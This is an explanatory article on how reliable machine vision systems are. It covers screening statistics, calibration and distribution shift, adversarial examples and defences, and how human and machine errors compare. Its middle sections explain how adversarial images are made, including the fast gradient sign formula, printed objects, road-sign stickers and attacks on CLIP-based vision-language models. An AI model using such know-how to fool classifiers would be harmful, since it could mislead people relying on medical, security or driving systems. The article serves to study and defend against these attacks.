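# How reliable are machine vision systems? Their errors and their record at detection and prediction

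## What it means for a vision system to be accurate or reliable

Machine vision is the use of computer programs to get information from images, such as whether a mammogram shows a tumour, what animal is in a photograph, or whether a portrait came from a camera or an image generator. Most current systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using examples.

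Machine vision systems have an uneven record. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (2025) reports that one program found pancreatic cancer on CT scans more accurately than a pool of 68 radiologists. Yet *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) found that general-purpose models almost never counted five legs on a five-legged dog, and *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models still miscount altered animals and objects. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "jagged intelligence" for profiles like this, in which a system succeeds at something hard but fails at something easy. The cancer and counting results are compatible, since they concern different programs scored on different images. But a person deciding whether to use such a system needs some vocabulary to work out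 what either result means for that decision.

### Classifiers and vision-language models

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image, or part of one, to a category. To train one, developers collect images for which they already know the right answer (the label). The network turns the pixel values of each image into a score for every category. The training procedure compares these scores with the label and adjusts each of the network's weights slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the collection, errors on these images become rare. Nobody tells a network trained to detect tumours, for example, what a tumour looks like. It relies on whatever patterns went together with the label in the training images, which may not be the ones a radiologist would point to.

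A large network can also get its training images right by fitting their accidental details, so its score on those images is very weak evidence of how it will do on new ones. Developers therefore hold some images back for testing. The researchers in the pancreatic study used scans from 2,224 patients for training and 86 for tuning (choosing among settings), and set aside scans from another 1,130 patients, from five hospitals, for the test. The value of such a test depends on where the held-out images come from. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes internal validation, on cases from the same population as the training set, from external validation, on people from another place, period or setting. The pancreatic test was external. A good internal result is evidence that the network can handle images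 it wasn't trained on, but only weak evidence that it will do well at another hospital.

A detector built for one task can do only that task. The pancreatic program, for example, takes a scan and gives a score for cancer. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so a user can ask it about tumours, legs or parking signs without any new training. Vo and colleagues describe two ways of building one. Developers either train a language model on text first and then attach a vision encoder (a network that converts an image into a form the language model can process), or they train on text and images together. Either way, the model learns a great deal from text, including that dogs have four legs, and Vo and colleagues argue that this knowledge can override what the image shows. A model that can take so many questions is also harder to evaluate, because its accuracy on one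 question is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, and often nobody has tested the question the user is asking.

### Alarms, misses and the base rate

In a detection task, the program decides whether a defined target is present. It usually produces a score and raises an alarm if the score is at or above a decision threshold, which somebody has to choose. Sensitivity is the share of real targets it flags, and specificity is the share of target-free cases it leaves unflagged. Lowering the threshold catches more targets but also sets off more false alarms, so neither figure means much without the other. For example, a program that flags every scan has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

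The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so statistics alone cannot set it, even for one model and one disease. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery by estimating the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Let p be that probability, B the benefit of advanced surgery to a woman with a malignant tumour, and H its harm to a woman with a benign one. Advanced surgery is worthwhile when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × H, or equivalently when p exceeds H / (H + B). Using the usual threshold of 10% therefore means treating the benefit as nine times the harm, and accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%.

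To compare programs without choosing a single threshold, researchers plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold and measure the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a program scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. ADNEX reached 0.91 on 894 women. But the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so Van Calster and colleagues show that it can stay high when the probabilities are badly wrong. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91, but no woman would come near the 10% threshold and surgeons would treat every tumour as benign. They therefore say that no particular AUC makes a model useful.

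A vision-language model that answers in words also has a threshold, though nobody chose it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, showed 19 models the same 198 face portraits and asked whether each was real or AI-made. Claude Fable 5 flagged all 132 AI-made portraits, but also 22.7% of the real photographs. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 96.2% of the AI-made portraits but recognised only 31.8% of the real ones as real. Llama 4 Maverick strongly favoured the answer "real" and caught only 9.1% of the portraits from one of the two generators. On a measure that separates the ability to tell the images apart from the tendency to favour one answer, Fable 5 was well ahead of adults in their twenties. Its badly placed threshold removed almost all of that lead on balanced accuracy, which gives real and AI-made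 images equal weight. Fable 5 scored 88.6% and the adults scored 88.5%.

Sensitivity is calculated only from cases that have the target, and specificity only from cases that lack it. Changing only the ratio between the two groups therefore changes neither figure, as *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) points out. But it can greatly change the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that have the target. Suppose that 6 in every 1,000 people screened have a cancer, and that a program has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. For 100,000 people, the counts are as follows.

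| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 540 | 4,970 | 5,510 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 94,430 | 94,490 |
| Total | 600 | 99,400 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,510 alarms, 540 are correct, or 9.8%. In general the positive predictive value is

(sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

and with a rare target the second term of the denominator dominates. Perfect sensitivity would lift the figure only to 10.8%, whereas a specificity of 99% would lift it to 35%. Now take the same program to a study in which 37% of the patients have cancer, the proportion in the comparison with radiologists on pancreatic scans. About 91% of its alarms would be correct, though nothing about the program has changed.

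Results from real screening are closer to those in the table. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* reports a specificity of 97.5% for an AI system at one of its thresholds, yet only 17.5% of the cases it flagged were cancers. The figure for the first human reader was 18.7%, so low predictive value is not limited to machines. In the British data in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), dividing the cancers found by the women recalled gives about 14% for both the program and the first reader. Whether that is tolerable depends on what an alarm leads to, since a false alarm is much less serious if it leads to a second look at the images than if it leads to an operation.

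In the same British study, the program's measured sensitivity depended on which cancers counted as targets. Kelly and colleagues followed the women for 39 months. When they included cancers that surfaced between screenings or at the next one, sensitivity was 54.1%. When they counted only the cancers that the original screening had found, it was 91.3%, but that count left out the cancers that the human readers had missed.

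### What an average leaves out

Accuracy, in the plain sense, is the share of test cases a system gets right. The program in the table has an accuracy of 95.0%. A program that never flagged anybody would find no cancer, yet its accuracy would be 99.4%.

Better averages exist, and balanced accuracy is one of them, but an average over a test set remains a different thing from reliability. Reliability here means the probability that a system does its task acceptably under stated conditions of use, with errors weighted by their harm. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a claim of reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions it covers and evidence gathered under those conditions, and that the evidence lapses when the system or its surroundings materially change. Few published accuracy figures come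 with all of that. (Putting a number on reliability is harder still, and takes records of use as well as tests.)

An average accuracy doesn't show which cases a system gets wrong. Two systems can have the same accuracy even if one fails on a recognisable type of case, which users can work around, and the other fails at random. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, but it applies equally to vision. In the mammography study, the program recalled 6.3% of women whose images came from an older type of scanner and 10.9% of those whose images came from a newer model by the same manufacturer. The overall rate of 6.5% would have been of little use to a clinic with the newer scanners.

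A model's average score can stay steady while its answers to individual images change. Kim and colleagues reran their portrait test with different labelled examples at the start of the prompt. The overall score of one model, Gemma 4 31B, barely moved (a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points) because the changes largely cancelled out, yet the model changed its answer about whether a portrait was real or fake at least once on 29% of the portraits. Some of these changes may be ordinary run-to-run noise rather than an effect of the examples, but they still matter to a person whose photograph is called a fake.

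An accuracy score also leaves out how severe each error is, so a missed aggressive cancer and an unneeded second look each count as one error. Rabanser and colleagues keep severity out of their overall reliability score and treat harm as a separate constraint. They argue that a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still average well. Treating harm separately seems right for medical and security uses, where rare errors often matter most.

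The scanner result is a small case of distribution shift, a difference between the images that developers trained or tested a system on and the images it processes in use. Kelly and colleagues found a larger shift in 2023, when they ran their program at 12 screening sites in London without letting it affect patients' care. They had set its threshold on images from 2016. The program flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, where the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Its AUC was 0.98, the same as on the older images, which means it still ranked the women as well as before. But the old threshold no longer fitted the new scores, a problem that the AUC alone would not have revealed. After the researchers adjusted the threshold, the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

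A system's calibration is the agreement between its stated confidence and how often it is right. Good calibration helps users tell in advance when the system is likely to be wrong. When a well-calibrated system gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are correct. A common way to measure calibration error is to sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share correct, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If a system gets 80 of 100 answers right at 90% confidence and 60 of another 100 right at 60% confidence, the gaps are 10 percentage points and 0. The calibration error is then 5 points.

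Good calibration helps a system pass doubtful cases to a person, but its confidence must also be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A program that gave everyone in the table a 0.6% chance of cancer would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it would never single anyone out. Kim and colleagues report that in the portrait study, confidence mostly failed to separate right answers from wrong ones, although the newest leading models had improved.

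When there is more than one reader, reliability depends partly on whether they miss the same cancers. If two readers each miss 10% of cancers, both will miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones, in which case the second reader catches no additional cancers. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, both miss 5.5%, more than five times the rate for independent misses. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and they warn against multiplying failure rates as if the parts were independent. A person and a machine may be a better pair. When Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second human reader with their program, the new pair found 231 cancers that two people had missed, and missed 40 that two people had found. However, if a program used by many hospitals tends to miss certain cancers,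 it will tend to miss them at all of those hospitals.

Different kinds of study measure different aspects of accuracy and reliability. Researchers alter images on purpose to find out how small a change can cause an error. Laboratory comparisons show whether machines and people err on the same images and in the same way, and tests built from images that people find easy reveal weaknesses that an ordinary test set can miss. Audits identify which cue in the image a classifier's answer depended on. Machines are usually compared with trained people in reader studies, where both judge the same stored images with known answers. Trials measure what changes when people work with the machine, and records of systems in use cover what happens afterwards, with each site's own scanners, patients and thresholds.

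## Images altered on purpose to cause errors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong, often with a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers make such images to find out how small a change can cause a model to misclassify a photograph it otherwise classifies correctly. A test on held-out images cannot measure this, because it covers only the images in the collection.

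### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a network that classifies a photograph correctly can misclassify a nearly identical copy. They took an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong category, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network put the image in that category. An exact search is impractical for a neural network, so they used an approximate one, which succeeded on every image they tried, for every network they studied. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a well-known network for recognising photographs, labelled a series of altered pictures "ostrich". The average change was about 0.65% of the brightness range.

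The way an image was changed mattered far more than the size of the change. When Szegedy and colleagues added heavy random noise to handwritten digits, people could hardly read them, but a network still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large left the digits easy to read but reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. The researchers described adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" that are rarely found by making random changes to an image.

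### Why many tiny changes can add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed both a much cheaper way to find such images and an explanation of why they exist. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the error, whereas their fast gradient sign method keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase it. The change it adds is

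η = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here J is the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, for a network with weights θ, an image x and the correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each colour value in the image, how quickly J would rise if that value increased. The sign function keeps only whether each of these numbers is positive or negative. Every colour value therefore changes by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the error.

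The explanation is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its own weight's sign, all the small effects push the score the same way. The score then shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the mean absolute weight and n is the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so n is 150,528. With a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and a change of 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, the shift is

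150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

If the score is a log-odds, as in logistic regression, a shift of 5.9 is enough to lower the model's confidence in the right answer from 95% to 5%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.01, moving each input up or down by 1/255 at random typically shifts the score by only about 0.015, 388 times less. This would explain why networks tolerate noise that makes a digit almost unreadable but fail on a change nobody can see.

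Goodfellow and colleagues supported the argument with logistic regression, a model with no hidden layers. Their model told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, but the rate rose to 99% when they altered the images with the fast gradient sign method. So the complexity of deep networks cannot be the whole cause. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of its altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%, so users could not have spotted the errors from its confidence. The changes were visible in these tests, but people could still read the digits easily.

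The arithmetic assumes that the weights do not shrink as images get larger, since halving the weights while doubling the number of inputs would leave the shift unchanged. It also assumes that a deep network behaves roughly like a linear model near a given image, and the evidence for this is mixed. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the score is exactly linear within a small region of possible images and its slopes change at the region's border. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that images and their fast gradient sign versions lie in different regions, and that the score is less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation.

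That seems right for a strict version of the explanation. But slopes can change at many borders and still point roughly the same way, and small changes would then still add up. Another result suggests that the approximation holds only over short distances. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites tests on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, in which the fast gradient sign method caused error rates of about 63–69% for changes of 2 to 32 brightness levels out of 255. If the networks were linear throughout, a step 16 times larger would shift the score 16 times as far, and the error rate should have climbed towards 100%.

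### Printed objects and road signs

In these experiments the researchers fed the altered file directly into the network. A camera adds blur, new angles and different lighting, which could easily erase a faint pattern. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, designed a surface pattern for a toy turtle that would fool a classifier on average over many simulated viewpoints and lighting conditions. They 3D-printed the turtle, and the classifier labelled it a rifle from most angles. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a stop sign. A road-sign classifier then labelled it a speed limit sign in most of the frames filmed from a moving car.

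Both teams had full access to the classifier they attacked, and both made changes that a person could see, although a driver would probably take the stickers for graffiti. The researchers had trained the road-sign classifier themselves, and it was not the driving system of a car on sale. The two studies therefore show that adversarial changes can still cause errors when seen through a camera, but they are weak evidence about how a complete vehicle would behave.

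### Why one altered image fools several models

An image altered to fool one network often fools others too, which researchers call transfer. Szegedy and colleagues altered images of digits to fool one classifier and then tested them on others. The share that also fooled the second classifier ranged from 2% to 87.1%, and was highest between two linear classifiers that differed only in one training setting. Transfer also occurred between networks trained on separate halves of the data. Adversarial examples therefore depend on more than the details of one training run, and adding a second program gives less protection than it would if the two programs' errors were independent.

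Goodfellow and colleagues attribute transfer, in which an altered image that fools one model also fools another, to the models' linearity. Models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so a change that lines up with one model's weights roughly lines up with another's. This doesn't explain why training produces weights that make the models vulnerable to such faint patterns.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue instead that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the category, though people don't use them and a tiny change can reverse them. Using these patterns makes a network more accurate, so training only for accuracy encourages their use. To test this, the researchers altered pictures slightly so that a network put them in a wrong category, then labelled them with that category. For example, a picture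 of a dog altered so that the network classified it as a cat was labelled "cat". To a person, the whole collection looks mislabelled. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures classified ordinary, unaltered photographs far better than chance, which was possible only if the alterations carried real information about the categories. This would also explain transfer, because different networks trained on similar photographs will learn the same patterns.

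The experiment shows that some adversarial changes carry real information, but not that all of them do. It is also compatible with much of the linear account. Goodfellow and colleagues explain how many faint changes can combine into a large one, while Ilyas and colleagues explain why a network would respond to faint patterns at all. The two accounts differ most in what they imply about fixing the problem. If the fragile patterns are informative, a network prevented from using them should lose some accuracy on ordinary images. If adversarial examples were only a side effect of networks being too linear, there would be less reason to expect that loss.

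### How far adversarial training has come

The main defence is adversarial training. At each step, the procedure searches for a small change that makes the network's error on a training image as large as possible, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ], with no element of δ larger than ε.

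Goodfellow and colleagues used a simpler version, training their network on a mix of ordinary digits and digits altered by the fast gradient sign method. This cut its error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, as expected from the arithmetic above. The network also became slightly more accurate on ordinary digits, so this training need not reduce accuracy when the task is easy.

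Progress since then has been difficult to measure, because a defence can look strong until someone tries the right attack on it. Researchers therefore report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a standard set of attacks. This figure is an upper bound, since a better attack could only lower it. A late 2020 version of the leaderboard in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* lists four proposed defences with robust accuracy of 1.35% or less, hardly better than no defence.

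*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) publishes tables of models' accuracy under attack, or robust accuracy, with entries up to 2024. An ordinarily trained network scores 94.78% on unaltered images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and 0.00% under attack. On ImageNet, an ordinary network falls from 76.52% to 0.00%. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in these tables is 73.71%, for a model from 2024, up from 65.87% in late 2020 and 44.04% for a well-known method of 2018. The table below gives the model that *RobustBench* ranks first on each of three tests. The last column comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares the accuracy of 186 robust models on unaltered images with that of normally trained networks of the same or a similar design. *VanillaBench* also lists higher robust accuracies for some of the same models, and its best figure on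 CIFAR-10 is 75.28%, for a different model from 2024.

| Test | Largest change per colour value | Best robust model, unaltered images | Same model, under attack | Mean cost in ordinary accuracy, all robust models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 8.5 points |

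Even the robust ImageNet model in the table is vulnerable on about a quarter of the photographs that it otherwise gets right. It is more accurate than the ordinary network on unaltered images (78.62% against 76.52%), but it also uses a larger and newer design. Bunzel's comparison is meant to remove that advantage, though for about half of the models he had to use a similar design instead of the same one. Among exact matches only, the mean accuracy lost to robustness falls to 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and hardly changes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Ilyas and colleagues' account would predict a persistent loss on photographs, though limited training data or network size could also contribute.

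A network that is robust to attack is not necessarily robust to other kinds of image damage. Croce and colleagues tested four models on CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network got 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image damage, but an ordinary network might work better where fog is expected and attacks are not.

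### Vision-language models

Many vision-language models get their vision encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches each of several captions. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) cites evidence that changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its full range can change CLIP's prediction. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, found that changes of up to 4/255 reduced one CLIP version's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.6% to 0%.

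Adversarial training from the start can take five to ten times as much computation as ordinary training, so most earlier attempts took a finished CLIP model and briefly retrained it on altered ImageNet pictures. This can reduce accuracy on other kinds of pictures, and testing on ImageNet alone can hide the loss. One such model, TeCoA, scored 74.9% on unaltered ImageNet pictures, close to the 75.5% of a comparable CLIP model, and 42.5% on altered ones. But on ObjectNet, a different set of photographs of objects, it scored 39.6% on unaltered pictures, while CLIP scored 68.9%.

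Wang and colleagues instead used altered images throughout CLIP's training. Their model scored 74.8% on unaltered ImageNet pictures and 60.0% on pictures altered to fool it, and the second score is about the same as that of the best specialised classifiers. They report little or no loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. However, their network was larger than the CLIP models they compared it with and learned from a different collection of images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on altered images. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, their model scored 46.1%, against 77.5% for CLIP. They also trained a full vision-language model on altered images and report that it was about 20 percentage points more robust than earlier versions.

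Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, investigated where in the network the robustness arises. They replaced parts of an ordinary CLIP model, one after another, with the same parts from an adversarially trained one. On one set of photographs, replacing only the first layer raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 55.0%, and replacing part of the next block as well raised it to 80.7%. The robust first layer suppressed fine detail and kept broad shapes, much as blurring does. Changes to the deeper layers mostly reduced accuracy on new kinds of image. The researchers therefore kept the original weights and changed only the processing at the start of the network. Averaged over 16 tests, their method beat an earlier robust CLIP model by 10.8 points on ordinary images and 4.4 points under attack. These are the developers' own measurements, and given how earlier defences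 fared, independent attacks would be a useful check.

### Do people share the weakness?

Adversarial examples would be weaker evidence that machines see differently from people if people made the same errors on the altered images. Three experiments found some overlap between people's responses and those of machines, but each gave people a different task.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs by adding a pattern meant to cause errors. They showed people each photograph for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two categories. People made more errors than when the researchers added the same pattern upside down, which kept the size of the change but not its fit to the picture. The pattern's content therefore had an effect beyond that of visual noise. However, the changes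 were larger than those in the leaderboard tests, and people had little time to look.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed about 1,800 people pictures that had fooled a machine and asked them, with no time limit, to guess which of two labels the machine had given. One label was the machine's real answer and the other was random. According to ZME Science, people picked the machine's answer 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This is a large effect, but predicting a machine's answer is different from making the same mistake. A person can see why a machine might call a pattern of stripes a bagel without believing that it is one. Choosing between two labels is also much easier than choosing among the hundreds available to the machine.

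Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, came closest to showing the same effect in people. They showed people two slightly altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even when the photograph contained no cat. With no time limit, people chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance. The margin was small, and people could produce it without mistaking the object for a cat. A change that makes a classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence shifts people's choices at most slightly in the same direction. This suggests that human vision is somewhat sensitive to the patterns that networks use, but in practice these alterations cause errors almost only in machines.

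There is some sign that adversarial training brings machine vision closer to human vision. When Wang and colleagues attacked their robust vision-language model, the changes that fooled it sometimes appeared as text that a person could read in the picture. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more severely in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed. For instance, one answered "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two answers. Each of the four classifiers in the study matched people's choices about half the time (48.6–51.3%), while the majority view of other people matched them 85.0–86.8% of the time.

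The first of these figures sounds worse than it is. Exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers matches any given human answer, so the four had to average about 50%. No single classifier did much better than the rest, though the study's design allowed for it. A fairer measure is how often people agreed with 17 other robust models that the researchers had not used to make the pictures. They agreed 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs, because these pictures were selected for disagreement. Still, robust models clearly don't place the boundaries between categories where people do, which matters for comparisons of human and machine errors in general.

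### Close failures and frequent failures

Robust accuracy counts an image as a failure if the attacks find even one harmful change within the limit. It doesn't measure what share of the possible changes are harmful, and nearly all of them may be harmless. In experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, adversarial changes of about 6% of the brightness range made two digit-recognition networks misclassify every image, while larger random noise, of 10%, caused no errors in either network.

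The ordinary ImageNet network that classifies 76.52% of unaltered photographs correctly has a robust accuracy of 0.00%. Robust accuracy matters more where somebody has a motive to cause an error and the means to alter the image, as a smuggler might at a security checkpoint. A hospital that controls its own scans has less reason to fear an attacker, and it cannot use robust accuracy to predict how many of next month's scans the program will get wrong. Blur, new scanners and unusual patients do cause errors there, but nobody has chosen them to be as harmful as possible, so the rate of these errors has to be measured on images from ordinary use.

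## Laboratory comparisons of human and machine errors

Researchers design adversarial examples to cause machine errors, so these images cannot show whether machines and people ordinarily have trouble with the same pictures. To find out, researchers give people and classifiers the same pictures, distorted in ways not aimed at any particular model, and compare which ones each gets wrong. A classifier's users can often guess when to distrust it if it fails on the pictures that people find hard, but its errors will surprise them if it fails on others.

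### How the experiments work

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 90 people with 52 models on the same pictures. The people gave 85,120 answers in a darkened laboratory. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, then a pattern of visual noise replaced it, and the person chose one of 16 everyday categories, such as chair, dog or aeroplane. If a model had learned ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the researchers converted its answers to the same 16, so any breed of dog counted as "dog".

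The researchers used 17 sets of altered pictures, because people and classifiers both get almost everything right on clear photographs, which would leave few errors to compare. Twelve sets applied a distortion such as noise or low contrast, mostly in graded steps, which shows how quickly accuracy falls as the picture gets worse. The other five turned the pictures into a different kind of image, such as a sketch or a black silhouette.

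Geirhos and colleagues kept the viewing time short to limit feedback in the human brain, where later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones. Most of these classifiers pass information in only one direction, from the pixels to the answer. The human scores therefore reflect a first glance, and people might do better with longer to look.

Early experiments of this kind compared confusion matrices, which are tables showing how often an observer mistakes each category for another. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) subtracts one table from another to find the categories that a network confuses more often than people do. *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017) reports that a network not trained on distorted pictures tended to put all heavily distorted ones into a single category. After further training on distorted pictures,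 a network's confusions looked more like people's. But a confusion matrix adds up errors over many pictures, so two observers could have identical matrices without ever misclassifying the same picture.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared observers picture by picture instead. They counted how often two observers were either both right or both wrong, and then corrected for chance, since two accurate observers will agree on most pictures even if their errors are unrelated. If the observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂, the agreement expected by chance is

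p_exp = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂),

and with an observed agreement of p_obs, the error consistency is

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp).

Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to measure agreement between raters, can also measure how much two observers' errors overlap. Kappa is 1 if the observers get exactly the same pictures wrong, 0 if their errors overlap only as much as they would by chance, and negative if they overlap less than that.

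Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 pictures right and a person gets 80 right. The agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If they actually agree on 80 pictures, kappa is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. At this level of agreement, they share only five errors, compared with the two expected by chance. The person gets the other five pictures that the classifier misclassifies right.

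A difference in accuracy also limits how high kappa can go, so kappa can be low partly because one observer is better than the other. In this example, even if the person got wrong every picture that the classifier got wrong, they would agree on only 90 pictures and kappa would be 0.62. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that kappa is easiest to interpret when the two accuracies are equal. Kappa then equals the share of answers that one observer would have to copy from the other, if it produced the rest independently.

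Kappa also treats all wrong answers alike. Two observers who both fail on a picture of a dog count as agreeing even if one answers "cat" and the other answers "truck". Nor does it capture the direction of confusions, since an observer might often take dogs for cats but rarely take cats for dogs. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) measures this lopsidedness as

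A = ‖C₀ − C₀ᵀ‖ / ‖C₀‖.

Each entry of the table C₀ is the share of pictures from one category that the observer put in another, with correct answers left out. C₀ᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If an observer calls 30% of dogs cats and 10% of cats dogs, A is about 0.89. It would be 0 if the two rates were equal and 1.41 if all the errors went one way. The direction of errors can matter a great deal in practice, since a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow is much more dangerous than one that makes the reverse error.

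### Machines err like other machines

When Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency in 2020, they found that classifiers shared very few errors with people beyond those expected by chance. In one test, which used pictures combining the shape of one object with the surface of another, the average kappa was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, did no better, at 0.066, and the much older AlexNet scored 0.080. But CORnet-S and ResNet-50 agreed closely with each other, at 0.711.

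A kappa near zero is good evidence that two observers work differently, though a high kappa would not prove that they work the same way. Part of the gap comes from the difference in accuracy. On silhouettes, people averaged 75% and the networks 54%, and two observers with those accuracies cannot have a kappa above about 0.56. That limit is still far above the near-zero values the researchers found on line drawings and mixed pictures.

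By 2021 the best models had caught up with people in accuracy on most of the 17 sets of altered pictures. Geirhos and colleagues found that the largest gains came from training on 14 million to 940 million pictures instead of about one million. More accurate models made more human-like errors on five of the sets, which included sketches, silhouettes and blurred pictures, but not on the other 12. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, came closest to people overall.

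The researchers could not fully explain CLIP's result. A large training set is not enough, since a model called Noisy Student learned from 300 million pictures and was more accurate than people overall, yet its errors were not especially human-like. Training an ordinary network on labels CLIP produced did not make it more robust. CLIP's training method also gave poor results with an older network design, so the advantage seems to depend on the method and the design together.

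Classifiers may make similar errors because they learn from similar pictures and pick up the same shortcuts, cues that predict the label but are not the object itself. In support of this, Geirhos and colleagues report that two networks of the same design trained on very different pictures shared fewer errors than two networks of different designs trained on the same pictures.

### How firm the rankings are

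Many of these kappas come from a few hundred pictures and a handful of people, and the 2021 study reported them without margins of error. Klein and colleagues estimated the margins by drawing thousands of random samples from the recorded answers, with replacement, and measuring how much each kappa varied across them. In simulations with 400 pictures, the 95% interval for a single kappa was about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference between people and machines in the 2021 study.

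Averaging over many sets of pictures makes the final scores more stable, and the main finding, that people agree with each other more than any model agrees with them, still held. But many of the reported differences between models were not statistically significant, and each model's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. In Brain-Score, a well-known benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain and uses the same human data, a version of CLIP came first on error consistency, but any of the other nine models in the top ten could have been second.

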